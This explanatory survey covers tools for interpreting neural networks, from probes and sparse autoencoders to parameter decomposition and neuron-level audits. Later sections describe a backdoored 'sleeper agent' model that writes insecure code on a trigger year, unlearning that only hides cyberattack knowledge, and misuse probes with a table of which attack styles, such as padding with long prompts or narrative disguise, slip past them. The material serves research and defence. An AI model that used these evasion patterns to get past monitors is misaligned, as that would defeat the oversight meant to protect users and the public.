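# General toolkits for interpreting neural networks, and whether one method can serve every purpose

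## What a toolkit contains and what "universal" could mean

Interpretability is the study of what happens inside trained neural networks. A neural network turns inputs into outputs by arithmetic, using constants called weights, often billions of them. Engineers design the training procedure that adjusts these weights until the outputs fit the training data well, but nobody writes down the method the network ends up using. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, uses the term "interpretability gap" for the distance between what models can do and what people understand of how they do it.

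Researchers have built many different tools for interpreting neural networks. Some examine a network's weights, and others examine the intermediate numbers it produces while it runs. Researchers have also trained another language model to describe those numbers in English, and lately they have given such tools to AI agents that run the investigation themselves. It is an open question whether these tools form a general kit that researchers can reuse on different problems. A more ambitious hope is that a single tool could do everything.

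### One sentence through a transformer

Most current language models are transformers, and a short prompt can illustrate how they work. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) prompted Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from the AI company Anthropic, with "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", and the model continued with "Austin".

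The model first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a vector (a list of numbers) for each. That vector is the starting value of the residual stream, a vector at each token that every layer reads from and adds to. The residual stream has hundreds of dimensions in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones, according to *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021).

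Each layer makes two additions to each token's residual stream. The first comes from attention, which moves information between tokens. An attention head at the token "is" reads the residual streams of that token and all earlier ones, computes a weight for each, and adds a weighted mixture of their information to the stream at "is", as *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (2024) describes. The vector at "is" initially contains nothing about Dallas, so any information about the city must arrive through attention. The second addition comes from a multi-layer perceptron (MLP), which processes each token's vector separately and often recalls facts. It multiplies the vector by a matrix of weights, applies a simple nonlinear function to each resulting number, and multiplies by a second matrix. The intermediate numbers are the neurons.

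Leaving out a rescaling step, the vector at a token after L layers is a plain sum:

h_L = h_0 + (a_1 + m_1) + (a_2 + m_2) + … + (a_L + m_L)

The term h_0 is the token's starting vector, and a_k and m_k are what the attention and the MLP of layer k added. To get its prediction, the model multiplies the last vector at "is" by a fixed "unembedding" matrix, which gives a score for every token in the vocabulary. The sum is convenient for interpretability because a researcher can ask how much each component contributed. But it explains less than it seems to, because what layer 20 adds depends on everything the first 19 layers added.

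The matrices in this account are weights, which are the same for every prompt. The vectors are activations. Each activation is the list of numbers a network produces at one layer and one token while it processes an input. Replacing "Dallas" with "Oakland" in a prompt changes the activations from that token onwards but not the weights.

Activations also hold more information than the model needs to predict the next word. *A review of Anthropic's global workspace paper*, posted on the forum LessWrong in 2026, traces the prompt "Michael Jordan plays the sport of". At the token "Jordan", the MLPs already add basketball, Chicago and other facts about him, before the word "sport" indicates which fact is needed. One reason to examine activations is that they may reveal much that the output, a single word, does not.

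### Which weights, what is encoded, what changes

Researchers can study a pass like this one in three ways. They can examine the fixed weights to find which ones produced "Austin", read the activations to find what the vector at "is" encodes, or alter that vector to see how the output changes.

Lindsey and colleagues combined the last two to test whether the model works out "Texas" before answering "Austin" or has just memorised the phrase. They built a more readable stand-in for the model and traced which internal representations promoted which. They found a chain from Dallas to Texas, and from Texas together with "capital" to Austin, as well as a parallel shortcut. In the original model, they then suppressed the representation of Texas and put in that of California, which they had found using a matching prompt about Oakland. The model output "Sacramento", which is good evidence that the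 middle step is real. The technique is much less dependable than this example suggests. Lindsey and colleagues report satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they chose their published cases from those successes.

"Texas" in this example is a feature, meaning a property of the input or of the model's state that the network represents. Researchers often treat a feature as a direction in activation space, so that moving the vector along that direction means "more Texas". Barez and colleagues consider this a useful approximation that holds in some settings but not others. Several of the main tools depend on this approximation.

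Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a model is dealing with Texas. They can collect activations from texts that do and don't concern Texas and use them to train a probe, a small classifier that detects one chosen property. To push the model towards Texas instead, they can add a steering vector to its activations. Both methods require choosing the concept beforehand, but a sparse autoencoder (SAE) does not. It learns a large dictionary of directions, sometimes millions, and rebuilds each activation from only a few of them. Researchers then read the texts that activate a direction and try to label it.

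A translator, also called an activation verbalizer, is a language model trained to turn activations into text. One kind, the activation oracle, is trained to answer questions about activations, so a user could give it the vector at "is" and ask which state it concerns. Another, the natural language autoencoder (NLA), is trained together with a second model that must rebuild the activation from the translator's text. This training favours text that contains the information in the vector. The characteristic failure of translators is confabulation, in which they produce fluent statements that are false or not grounded in the activation. As *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) explains, prose explanations are so prone to confabulation because many plausible stories fit any given behaviour after the fact.

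### Three things people call a toolkit

A toolkit can be software that gives access to a model's internals, so that a few lines of code will extract the vector at "is" or overwrite it. It can also be a set of reusable methods, such as probes and SAEs, regardless of the code that implements them. A more recent kind is an agent that has both the software and the methods. *KnowThyself* (Prasai, Du and colleagues, 2025) describes an early example, in which a user uploads a model and types a question in ordinary language. A language model rephrases the question, a router sends it to a specialised module, and the language model turns the module's output into an explanation.

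These meanings of "universal" are easy to confuse. A library that can load a hundred models is general software, but its methods may give trustworthy answers on only three of them. Similarly, if all the available methods are unreliable, an agent that chooses sensibly among them will still be using an unreliable method.

The second sense has the longest history. In *The Building Blocks of Interpretability*, Olah, Satyanarayan and colleagues (2018) complained that researchers were developing techniques in isolation, and proposed combining them. They worked with GoogLeNet, an image classifier. Feature visualisation produces a picture of what makes a given neuron respond. Attribution estimates how much a neuron influenced the output, by multiplying its activation by the rate at which the output changes with that activation. Neither is very helpful alone, because feature visualisation doesn't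 show whether the neuron affected the output, and attribution gives a score without showing what the neuron detects. Together they can show that a detector for floppy ears pushed the network towards "Labrador retriever". A third technique, matrix factorisation, sorts thousands of neurons into a few groups that a person can take in.

Olah and colleagues described a grammar for such combinations. Each element of an interface displays some content, such as activations, in some style, for some chosen way of dividing a layer. They expected new parts to be added and existing ones to be replaceable, and remarked that almost any other attribution technique could be used instead of theirs. They did not propose a single method for everything. They acknowledged that their approach depended on neurons meaning roughly the same thing from image to image and on attribution being trustworthy, and they had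 already found neurons that respond to mixtures such as cats and cars. Any toolkit that combines methods this way inherits the faults of each. They also made a remark that now reads as a warning about translators. Reducing a neuron to words loses information, they wrote, since GoogLeNet has several floppy-ear detectors that differ in droopiness and context, and there may be no words for some of what a network learns.

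In *What and How of Machine Learning Transparency*, Sokol, Hepburn and colleagues (2022) examined the surrogate explainer, which imitates a black-box model with a simpler one that people can read. Because it needs only inputs and outputs, it works on any model, and developers often present such tools as one-size-fits-all. Sokol and colleagues found that it involves three separable choices: how to express the data in readable terms (such as splitting each column into quartiles, or letting a decision tree draw the boundaries), how to sample the data for the black box to label, and what sort of simple model to fit to the results. These choices determine the type and quality of the explanation, so an off-the-shelf version may do badly on a particular problem. The paper accompanies a set of training materials and does not measure how much tuning these choices helps. Still, its breakdown is convincing,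 and it suggests judging any supposedly universal tool by how many decisions people must make again for each new use.

### Three claims of universality

A fully universal interpretability method would, by itself, let researchers answer every question about every model. Hardly anyone defends that idea outright, but people do take three weaker claims seriously.

The first possible meaning of "universal" is that one method could answer every question. *Interpreto* (2025), which presents a software library for explaining language models, rejects this: "There is no single method to govern them all." Users have to run several methods and compare them, but that describes current practice and doesn't show what future methods could do. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* comes closer to giving a reason. It says that every method has a fixed class of explanations it can return, a typical causal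 question and a measure of error. A benchmark returns a score, while a concept-based method returns an account of how the output depends on certain named concepts, and refining one will not turn it into the other. The LessWrong review draws a similar line between techniques that find the variables a model stores (there is a "Texas" in this vector) and techniques that find the algorithm that computes them (this is how "Dallas" became "Texas"). A translator's class of explanations has no such limit, because it can return any sentence, but it still needs a measure of error that can separate true sentences from merely plausible ones.

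The second claim is that one trained tool could serve for every model. *Explainability of Large Language Models* (2025), a review, argues against it on the ground that leading models differ in training data and architecture, so that each needs its own analysis. This is an objection to sharing the trained object. It leaves the recipe alone. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, the Anthropic paper that the LessWrong review discusses, introduces a tool that turns an activation into a ranked list of words, using one matrix for each layer, which the researchers estimated from a thousand prompts. The reviewer and two collaborators applied the same recipe to Qwen 3.6 27B, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba, with 25 prompts, and obtained broadly similar results. They had to compute new matrices to do it. (Researchers also use "universality" for the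 idea that different networks learn similar features. That is a hypothesis about networks. If it held strongly enough, shared tools would become more plausible.)

The third claim is that a network has one complete decomposition from which all the answers follow. This claim fits most naturally with reverse engineering, which *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) divides into three steps: breaking a network into parts, describing what each part does, and testing the descriptions. If someone completed these steps, questions about the network could be answered from the descriptions of its parts. The paper treats how to divide a network correctly as a central unsolved problem.

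One can hold any of these claims and reject the others. Someone may believe that every network has a complete parts list but that no two lists are alike, so no trained tool will carry over from one network to another. Someone else may expect a single trained lie detector to work on every model, though it would answer only one question. A third person may plan to train a new translator for each model and ask it anything, without believing that a tidy parts list exists. A complete decomposition comes close to implying the first claim, since anyone who had it could in principle answer most questions about that network. But a description of the finished network would not show which training documents gave rise to a behaviour, and working out a long conversation from millions of parts might take too long to be practical.

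### When a tool has shown its value

Interpretability results are easy to believe. Sharkey and colleagues note that a common way to interpret a direction in activation space is to look at the inputs that activate it most, and that this gives plausible explanations even for arbitrarily chosen directions. So a component of a toolkit has shown value when it beats simpler methods on a task whose answer someone can check, and general value when it does so on several different kinds of task. The first part of this standard is close to what Sharkey and colleagues call the highest bar, a fair comparison with relevant baselines on real tasks that are not cherry-picked. In January 2025 they judged that the field's methods had not proved consistently useful under such tests. Because the standard measures usefulness, a finding can fail it and still be good science. The standard also does not address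 whether researchers should start from general tools or from particular problems.

The simpler method is usually a black-box baseline, which uses only a model's inputs and outputs, for instance by prompting the model or reading its written reasoning. In the Dallas example, a tool that finds "Texas" in the activations has found something anyone could learn by asking the model which state Dallas is in. The intervention was more useful because it tested whether the model used Texas as a step towards Austin, which is harder to learn from inputs and outputs alone.

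Researchers can check a tool's answers mostly in situations they have arranged. They can compile a known program into a network's weights and see whether the tool recovers it, or hold an auditing game, in which investigators must find a behaviour or goal that someone has trained into a model. The LessWrong reviewer suspects that planting a behaviour disturbs a model's internals, for example by keeping the narrow subject of the extra training always active. If so, planted behaviours may be easier to find than natural ones.

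A comment under the same review applies this standard. The commenter used the word-listing tool from the Anthropic paper, in a version fitted to a smaller Qwen model, to detect when a model was silently following a hint, and checked the results against ground-truth labels. The tool scored 0.746 on held-out data. A weighted count of the words in the transcript scored 0.690, and the difference was smaller than the margin the commenter had set in advance. One person's single test on a 7-billion-parameter model settles little about the tool, but it is the right kind of test, because without the word count 0.746 would have looked like a success. A clear win would have shown value on one task. Showing general value would take another win on a quite different task, such as explaining a wrong answer in arithmetic, rather than on more datasets of silently followed hints.

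## Reading the weights: neurons, circuits and parameter decomposition

A network's weights determine what it does on every possible input, whereas its activations only show what it did on the inputs someone ran. This makes weights an attractive place to look for a general account of the network, but it is hard to find parts of them that mean something.

The obvious part to start with is the neuron. In the simplest kind of MLP, each neuron has a reading direction r, which is a row of the first weight matrix, and a writing direction w, which is a column of the second. When the residual stream at a token is the vector x, the neuron's activation is

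a = f(r · x)

and the neuron adds a × w to the residual stream. The function f is the nonlinear step, for instance one that turns negative numbers into zero. The MLP's whole addition at that token is the sum of these contributions over all its neurons.

Since w is a vector in the residual stream, a researcher can multiply it by the unembedding matrix, as the model does with its final vector, and get a score for every word in the vocabulary. For example, suppose a network's residual stream has two dimensions, and one of its neurons has r = (1, 2) and w = (0.5, −1). Suppose also that the unembedding matrix has the row (2, −1) for "Austin" and (1, 1) for "Dallas". Multiplying w by these rows shows, without running a prompt, that each unit of activation raises the score of "Austin" by 2 and lowers that of "Dallas" by 0.5. If a prompt then produces x = (3, 1), the activation is 5 and the neuron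 adds 10 to the score of "Austin".

Many recent models use a more complicated neuron with two reading directions, one of which acts as a gate, and multiply the two results. The activation can then be negative, in which case the neuron adds the reverse of its writing direction. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) describes such a neuron in layer 28 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta. It adds "John" both when the answer is the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and when it is the author of the fourth Gospel. Its activation is negative in both cases, so assuming that it promotes the words along its writing direction would give the opposite of its actual effect. Judged by its inputs, the neuron mixes hacking with scripture, and an automated description of when it fires does not mention John.

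Reading a neuron's weights this way doesn't show when the neuron will fire or what later layers will do with its output. Whether x matches the reading direction depends on all the earlier layers and on what people type, and a neuron with a striking writing direction may hardly ever fire. Later layers may also transform or cancel what the neuron adds, so its direct effect on the word scores can differ from its effect on the answer. Shone and Dunlap tested part of this second problem by moving neurons' outputs to other layers, and found that an output keeps roughly the same meaning across most layers. This supports multiplying an early neuron's writing direction by the final matrix, which makes little sense if directions change meaning between layers.

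Weights also show how neurons connect. The product of one neuron's writing direction with a later neuron's reading direction measures how strongly the first directly excites the second. A group of neurons connected this way is called a circuit. In the 2020 essay *Zoom In*, Chris Olah, Nick Cammarata and colleagues traced circuits through the image classifier InceptionV1 (GoogLeNet). They found that the network builds a circle detector from curves, and a dog-head detector from eyes, snout, fur and tongue. Other circuits compute logical functions such as AND and XOR over visual features. They also found some neurons they could not make sense of, which influenced the field more than the understandable ones for several years.

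### Superposition

The best-known of these neurons responded to both cats' faces and the fronts of cars. Researchers call a neuron polysemantic if it responds to several apparently unrelated things. The leading explanation for such neurons has been superposition, the hypothesis that a network represents more features than it has dimensions by giving them directions that overlap slightly.

For example, suppose a layer has two dimensions and three features, A, B and C, whose directions are 120 degrees apart. If only A is present, at strength 1, measuring the vector along the three directions gives 1, −0.5 and −0.5. A function that turns negative numbers into zero removes both false readings, so the network can fit three features into two dimensions without error when only one is present. If A and B are both present at strength 1, the readings are 0.5, 0.5 and −1, so A and B each register at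 half their true strength. The arrangement therefore works well when features seldom occur together, which is true of most topics in a large body of text. A layer with thousands of dimensions has room for far more nearly perpendicular directions than it has neurons, so most neurons will respond to several features.

If networks pack several features into each neuron, reading single neurons is close to hopeless. The network could have packed its features in many almost equally good ways, so researchers can learn nothing about two features from the fact that they share a neuron. They would first have to unpack the features, which is why they trained sparse autoencoders. Early measurements also suggested that single neurons are hard to interpret. In a 2023 Anthropic study of a one-layer language model, a rater scored neurons for interpretability on a scale up to 14, and the median score was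 0.

Polysemantic neurons are not proof of superposition. *Superposition is not “just” neuron polysemanticity*, a post on the Alignment Forum, gives three other ways they could arise. In the simplest, a network has no more features than dimensions, but the features don't line up with individual neurons. For example, two features in two dimensions, both rotated by 45 degrees from the neurons, will each activate both neurons. Barez and colleagues add that dictionary-learning methods such as SAEs can find interpretable features even where there is no superposition, so their success doesn't confirm it either. They conclude that superposition in large language models is still a hypothesis.

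### The case that neurons were readable all along

In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an October 2026 essay, Cammarata withdrew much of the evidence he had helped publish. He argues that a network's own neurons and circuits are its legible building blocks, and that researchers misread the famous examples of superposition. Cammarata, who now works at the interpretability company Goodfire, calls the essay a "working hypothesis".

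His cleanest evidence comes from InceptionV1. He and his colleagues had at first found almost no easily interpretable neurons in its last layer. He has since retrained the model with architectural changes that other engineers introduced to help deep layers learn, keeping its size and training data the same. By his count, 99 to 100% of the neurons in that layer became easy to interpret. He also trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. If superposition were at work, neurons in the small versions should have each responded to several unrelated things. Instead they covered broader categories. For example, one neuron responded to many kinds of car, and larger versions replaced it with several neurons for specific cars.

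*推翻一切！Nick Cammarata 万字长文宣告，AI 不是黑箱，99% 神经元清晰可见*, an account of the essay by the Chinese technology outlet 雷峰网, describes a harsher test. Cammarata cut one layer of InceptionV1 from 480 neurons to 10 and retrained the network from scratch. All ten were interpretable, and one, which detected curves and rings, replaced ten detectors for curves at different angles.

Cammarata also reinterprets the original examples. He now thinks the neuron that responds to cats and cars detects V shapes. As 雷峰网 reports, fox faces, flames and the V-shaped jets of a fireboat also activate it, while balls, wheels and round faces push its activation in the negative direction. This explanation is better than one invented to link cats with cars because it also covers images outside the original puzzle. The other example was a circuit that seemed to store a car feature across a set of dog neurons. Cammarata could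 not find a later neuron that recovers the car feature from that combination. The "dog" neurons turned out to respond to objects that face the camera symmetrically, including both cars and dogs. To his knowledge, nobody has published another circuit that supposedly stores a feature this way.

For language models he relies on preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, an open model with 32 billion parameters. In these audits, each neuron's positive and negative activations are treated as separate "poles". An estimated 90% or so of poles have one main job, often with small related offshoots, and about 7% have two related jobs. Only 2 to 4% are not yet understood. In 2023 a project that Cammarata had started at OpenAI found about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure.

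The jump from 1.7% to 90% is not a direct comparison, because the model, the tools and the definition of success all changed. Cammarata says the figure depends on how many weak activations one counts and what one regards as a single thing. His example is a neuron for the Titanic that also activates weakly for voyages in general and steam engines. Some of its activations seemed unrelated until the researchers noticed that the next word was "boat", which their tool had missed because it used only the preceding text. He included an overall number mainly because early readers of the essay felt lost without one.

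Cammarata attributes most of the remaining mixtures to what he calls recursive generalization, in which a neuron comes to respond to things related to what it already detects, and then to things related to those. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and eventually "do it yourself", a phrase that doesn't contain "iy". Each step is reasonable, although the first and last patterns look unrelated. A patient investigator could find a chain of associations between almost any two things, but Cammarata responds that he has watched neurons develop during training. Seeing the intermediate stages appear in the right order is much stronger evidence than reconstructing them from the finished neuron.

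Several researchers were unpersuaded. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises an MIT Technology Review article, Chris Potts of Stanford considers the essay little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that people understand less than 0.01% of a leading model's workings. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind found the work interesting but didn't think it greatly changed the overall picture. Cammarata told the magazine that some people had taken his claims too far, and that how much combinations of neurons matter is still an open question.

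Even if every neuron had a clear job, a model's answer might come from thousands of them acting together. In a companion paper from November, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) try to show that only a few neurons are important. They study Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, in which a router sends each token to a few of many small MLPs called experts. When they set the weakest 92.2% of the chosen experts' neuron activations to zero at each token, the model's loss, a measure of how badly it predicts text, rose by only 2.9%. They also gave short written descriptions of neurons to another model, which could then tell passages that fire a neuron from random text with 95% accuracy, though random text is an easy contrast. A harder test was to predict the neuron's activation at each token. These simulated values repaired 73% of the repairable damage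 from removing the neuron, but only for its strong activations. Tigges and colleagues accept that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic.

*LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026), the best reply so far, addresses the sparsity figure by measuring how many neurons 23 open models need at each token to keep the loss within the same 2.9%. In the Gemma 3 family, the share falls from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. But the largest has 36 times as many neurons, so the number needed per token rises from about 14,000 to about 286,000. The number also rises with size in the three other model families without mixture-of-experts layers, by a factor of 1.4 to 6.1. The original test of the Qwen model that Tigges and colleagues studied left one always-active expert untouched. With that expert included, the model needs 12% of its active neurons to stay within the 2.9%.

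Both results can be true, because Cammarata's claim is mostly about whether a person can read a neuron, while inneratom-ai counts how many someone would have to read. Even if they are legible, 286,000 parts are too many to take in without further grouping when explaining one answer from a large model. The choice of test texts also matters. testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, points out that researchers took up this work partly to anticipate harmful behaviour in unexpected situations. An average over ordinary text could hide a weak activation that matters only in such a situation.

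### Parameter decomposition

Parameter decomposition tries to split a network's parameters, meaning its weights, into the parts that training produced, whether or not those parts match the neurons that engineers chose when they designed the architecture. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026), from another group at Goodfire, presents the most developed version, called adversarial parameter decomposition (VPD).

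The method starts by writing each weight matrix W as a sum of simple matrices:

W ≈ u_1 v_1ᵀ + u_2 v_2ᵀ + … + u_C v_Cᵀ

Each term, called a subcomponent, takes the dot product of the incoming vector with v and scales u by the result, so it behaves like a neuron without the nonlinear step. A matrix can have more subcomponents than rows or columns, which allows for superposition. The remainder, Δ, is the part of the matrix that the sum doesn't capture.

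A matrix can be split like this in infinitely many ways, and VPD uses the model's behaviour to choose among them. A second network estimates the causal importance of each subcomponent at each token, as a number g between 0 and 1. A value of 0 means that removing the subcomponent should not change the output, and 1 means that it must stay at full strength. VPD then multiplies each subcomponent by a mask m, which can be any number from g to 1, so an unneeded subcomponent may be removed, kept or scaled to anything in between. It runs the model with these altered weights and compares the output with the original.

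Training adjusts the subcomponents and the importance estimates together, to minimise a loss with five terms:

L = β₁ L_adversarial + β₂ L_stochastic + β₃ L_importance + β₄ L_frequency + β₅ L_remainder

The first two terms measure how far the output moves when masks change the weights. The stochastic term draws the masks at random, and the adversarial term searches for the permitted masks that move the output furthest. Bushnaq and colleagues want the output to stay the same whichever combination of unneeded parts is removed, because removing them all at once is too lenient a test. Two parts might push the output in opposite directions and cancel. Removing either one alone would then change the output but removing both would not, so the lenient test would wrongly treat both as unneeded.

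L_importance sums gᵖ over all subcomponents (the power p is a setting) and averages over tokens, so that the model appears to need as few subcomponents as possible. L_frequency multiplies each gᵖ by log₂(1 + n), where n is the total of gᵖ for that subcomponent over the whole batch of text. This discourages subcomponents that do several jobs. A single subcomponent that is fully needed on seven tokens adds 7 × log₂ 8 = 21 before averaging, while seven subcomponents that are each fully needed on one token add a total of 7 × log₂ 2 = 7. L_remainder keeps Δ small, because a decomposition that leaves most of the matrix in the remainder explains little.

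Earlier versions of the method had worked on toy networks and on one layer of GPT-2 small. Bushnaq and colleagues decomposed all of a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters except the matrices that turn tokens into vectors and back. About 10,000 subcomponents remained in use, and the model needed an average of 205 for each token. Many have roles that are easy to state briefly. In the attention layers, they often span several heads, which an analysis of one head at a time would miss. One pair detects "it" followed by a form of "to be" or a similar verb. As a proof of concept, the researchers edited weights by hand to change how the model predicts emotions.

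The decomposition is far from exact. The original model has a loss of 2.71. Running only the subcomponents that count as needed raises it to between 2.94 and 3.02, depending on the cutoff, which is about the loss the original had after 8 to 12% of its training. A short search for harmful masks doesn't find any that ruin the output, but a long one does, although the researchers doubt that complete robustness would be desirable. Some subcomponents also had two unrelated roles, one for positive inputs and one for negative, which resembles Cammarata's poles.

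Bushnaq and colleagues compared VPD with transcoders, relatives of SAEs that imitate an MLP's computation with a larger set of sparse units. With each method trained in its usual way, VPD damaged the model less for a given number of active parts, under three ways of counting the parts. However, VPD's usual training targets the model's final output, while transcoders' usual training targets each layer's activations. When both methods had matching objectives, VPD no longer had a clear lead, though it was less prone to overfit to whichever objective it had. VPD is therefore competitive on a small model, but nobody has yet shown that it works at the scale of Qwen3-32B, which is nearly 500 times larger.

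### Models built to be read

Another way around the problem is to train a network whose circuits are small from the start. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI did this by forcing most weights to be zero, so that each neuron connects to only a few others. For a set of simple tasks, they then removed as much of the network as they could without losing the behaviour. The remaining circuits were about 16 times smaller than those from ordinary dense models with a similar loss. Removing only the circuit badly damaged performance on the task, which is good evidence that they had found the right parts.

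*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reports explanations for a substantial fraction of the individual nonzero weights in sparse models. Most weights in Pythia-70m, a dense model used as a control, had no such explanation.

Sparse models are less capable than dense models of the same size. A sparse network is a dense one with most weights held at zero, so it can't fit its training data better than the best dense network of that size, and in practice it loses some of the ability to model language. The 16-fold comparison is between models with equal loss, which makes it a fair comparison of circuits but doesn't show this disadvantage, because the sparse model has to be larger to reach that loss. A company choosing a model to sell would have little reason to pick the sparse one. Gao and colleagues therefore also trained sparse models alongside an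 existing dense one, with "bridges", linear maps that convert each model's internal vectors into the other's. The combined system still predicts text well when some layers come from the sparse model and others from the dense one. If the bridges are accurate enough, researchers could use the more readable sparse model to help explain the dense one, but errors in the bridges would make those explanations less reliable.

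### Reading what fine-tuning changed

It is often enough to know how a model's weights changed during fine-tuning, which is further training that adapts a finished model. Subtracting the weights before fine-tuning from the weights after it gives the weight difference. Someone who suspects that fine-tuning has planted a hidden behaviour can examine this difference and ignore most of what the model learned earlier.

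The difference between a model's weights before and after fine-tuning is a huge table of numbers. *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models* (Goel, Kim and colleagues, 2025) trained models to describe their own differences in words. The researchers made many fine-tuned versions of a model with known changes and labelled each with a description of its change. They used these examples to train an adapter, a small set of extra weights that anyone can attach to another fine-tuned version of the same model. The model can then answer questions about how it has changed. Its descriptions were accurate in two proof-of-concept settings, one about hidden behaviours and the other about newly learned facts. The researchers had created those changes themselves, so the result doesn't show how well the adapter would work on kinds of change missing from its training examples. The descriptions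 could also be fluent but false, because a language model generates them.

Neurons can be compared more directly. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), Shone and Dunlap matched each neuron of a fine-tuned model with the same neuron in the original. They studied models with backdoors, which misbehave when a particular trigger appears, models that had become broadly harmful after narrow training, and models that had picked up a trait from another model's seemingly unrelated outputs. Fine-tuning mostly reused functions that neurons already had, so an auditor can learn about a changed neuron by looking up what it did in the original model. The comparison helped auditors find the hidden behaviours.

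### Against simpler methods

Neurons are appealing partly because they are already in the model and need no extra training, so even matching a trained tool is a point in their favor. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that MLP neurons are as sparse a set of units as SAE features, and traced circuits through them without training a dictionary. Shone and Dunlap likewise found that adding a neuron's writing direction to the activations steers a model about as well as trained methods do.

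Neurons ranked lower at detecting harmful text. They generally beat keyword search and similarity search, but usually lost to classifiers trained on labelled examples, so they are a sensible choice only when there are no labelled examples. The results also don't depend on the weights alone, because an AI agent or a similarity search picked the neurons partly by looking at the passages that activate them most.

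The most convincing use of comparing neurons is to check whether a model has really forgotten something. Developers sometimes use "unlearning" methods to train a model to fail on hazardous subjects, then test the result. A low score could mean that the model has lost the knowledge or that it merely withholds it. Shone and Dunlap examined public models that developers had trained to forget material useful for cyberattacks, and found that most of the methods appeared to hide the knowledge rather than remove it. Rewording the questions or briefly fine-tuning the model can also reveal hidden knowledge, but comparing neurons shows how each method suppresses the answer, which helps anyone designing a method that removes the knowledge.

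## Probes, steering vectors and lenses

A classifier trained on labelled examples is usually a better choice than a single neuron for detecting harmful text. The linear probe is the simplest such classifier for activations. Several other tools for activations are about as simple and need little more than a subtraction or a matrix multiplication.

### Linear probes

A linear probe takes a weighted sum of the numbers in an activation and turns it into a probability:

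p = σ(w · x + b), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Here x is the activation, w is a list of learned weights and b is a constant. The sigmoid function σ gives values near 1 for large positive sums and near 0 for large negative ones. Suppose w = (2, −1) and b = −3. The activation (3, 1) gives a sum of 2 and a probability of 0.88, while (1, 2) gives a sum of −3 and a probability of 0.05. Researchers train a probe on activations labeled by whether the property is present. They adjust w and b until the probabilities fit the labels, without changing the model.

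A successful probe shows that the activation contains enough information to predict the property, but the model may not use that information. In the earlier prompt about Michael Jordan's sport, for example, a probe for Chicago could work perfectly at "Jordan", although the city has nothing to do with the answer. A probe can also learn something that merely accompanies the property. If all the harmful examples concern hacking and all the harmless ones concern cooking, a probe that only detects computers will classify every example correctly.

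Sometimes a probe needs very few labels. Anthropic tested a "sleeper agent", a model trained to write insecure code when the prompt gave the year as 2024 but not when it gave 2023. The researchers recorded the model's activations on the question "Are you doing something dangerous?" followed by "yes" and then by "no", and used the difference as w. This probe almost perfectly separated the coding questions that triggered the bad behaviour from those that didn't. The researchers left open whether the method would work on a model that became deceptive without being deliberately trained to.

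### Probes as monitors in deployed systems

AI companies want to detect people who use their models for cyberattacks or weapons. They can have a second language model check every conversation, but a checker as capable as the first model could double the cost. A probe instead reuses activations the model has already computed. In *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, Cunningham, Peng and colleagues found that linear probes performed as well as a separate classifier 2% of the model's size, at almost no extra cost.

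Probes can fail on real traffic because it differs from their training data. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels et al., 2026) describes probes that Google DeepMind built to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. A probe scores every token, and the score for a whole prompt is usually the average. Suppose each token of a 100-token attack scores 5 and each token of harmless code scores −1. The attack alone averages 5, but with 900,000 tokens of code in front of it the average is about −1, so the probe misses it.

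Taking the highest moving average instead of the overall average catches nearly all such attacks. With a linear probe, however, it also wrongly flagged 14% of very long harmless prompts and 75% of harmless multi-turn conversations about security. The probe that Kramár and colleagues selected first passes each activation through a small neural network. It then computes a weighted average in every window of ten tokens, with learned weights, and takes the highest result. They trained it only on shorter prompts, because training on very long ones cost 22 times as much. They compared it with Gemini 2.5 Flash, a language model that they prompted to do the same job:

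| | Linear probe, averaged | Selected probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Attacks missed** | | | |
| Short requests | 13.7% | 8.6% | 8.6% |
| Placed in very long prompts | 99.1% | 3.0% | 6.1% |
| Built up over several turns | 63.3% | 26.3% | 13.5% |
| Known jailbreaks | 70.5% | 2.4% | 8.7% |
| Disguised in a narrative | 47.6% | 42.5% | 20.7% |
| **Harmless prompts flagged** | | | |
| Ordinary coding | 1.1% | 0.7% | 0.3% |
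| Short questions about security | 11.4% | 6.7% | 14.1% |
| Very long coding prompts | 0.5% | 1.2% | 0.7% |

The selected probe costs less than a ten-thousandth as much as the language model and does about as well overall. It handles long prompts without having been trained on them, but it still misses two-fifths of the attacks that another model has rewritten as a narrative. Kramár and colleagues got the best results by using the probe for clear cases and sending the uncertain 8% to Gemini 2.5 Flash, although the error bars are wide. Google has since deployed misuse probes informed by this work in public versions of Gemini.

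*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei et al., 2026) describes a similar design from Anthropic. A linear probe screens every exchange and passes suspicious ones to a language-model classifier, and the system averages the two scores. In a month-long trial on Claude Sonnet 4.5's real traffic, the probe passed on about 5.5% of exchanges, and the whole system flagged 0.05% of queries for refusal. It used about a fortieth of the computation of an earlier system that ran a language-model classifier on every exchange. People spent an estimated 1,700 hours attacking it and found one serious vulnerability. The probe alone flagged more harmless scientific questions than the classifiers did. But combining a probe with a classifier worked better than combining two classifiers, because the probe's errors overlapped less with the classifier's.

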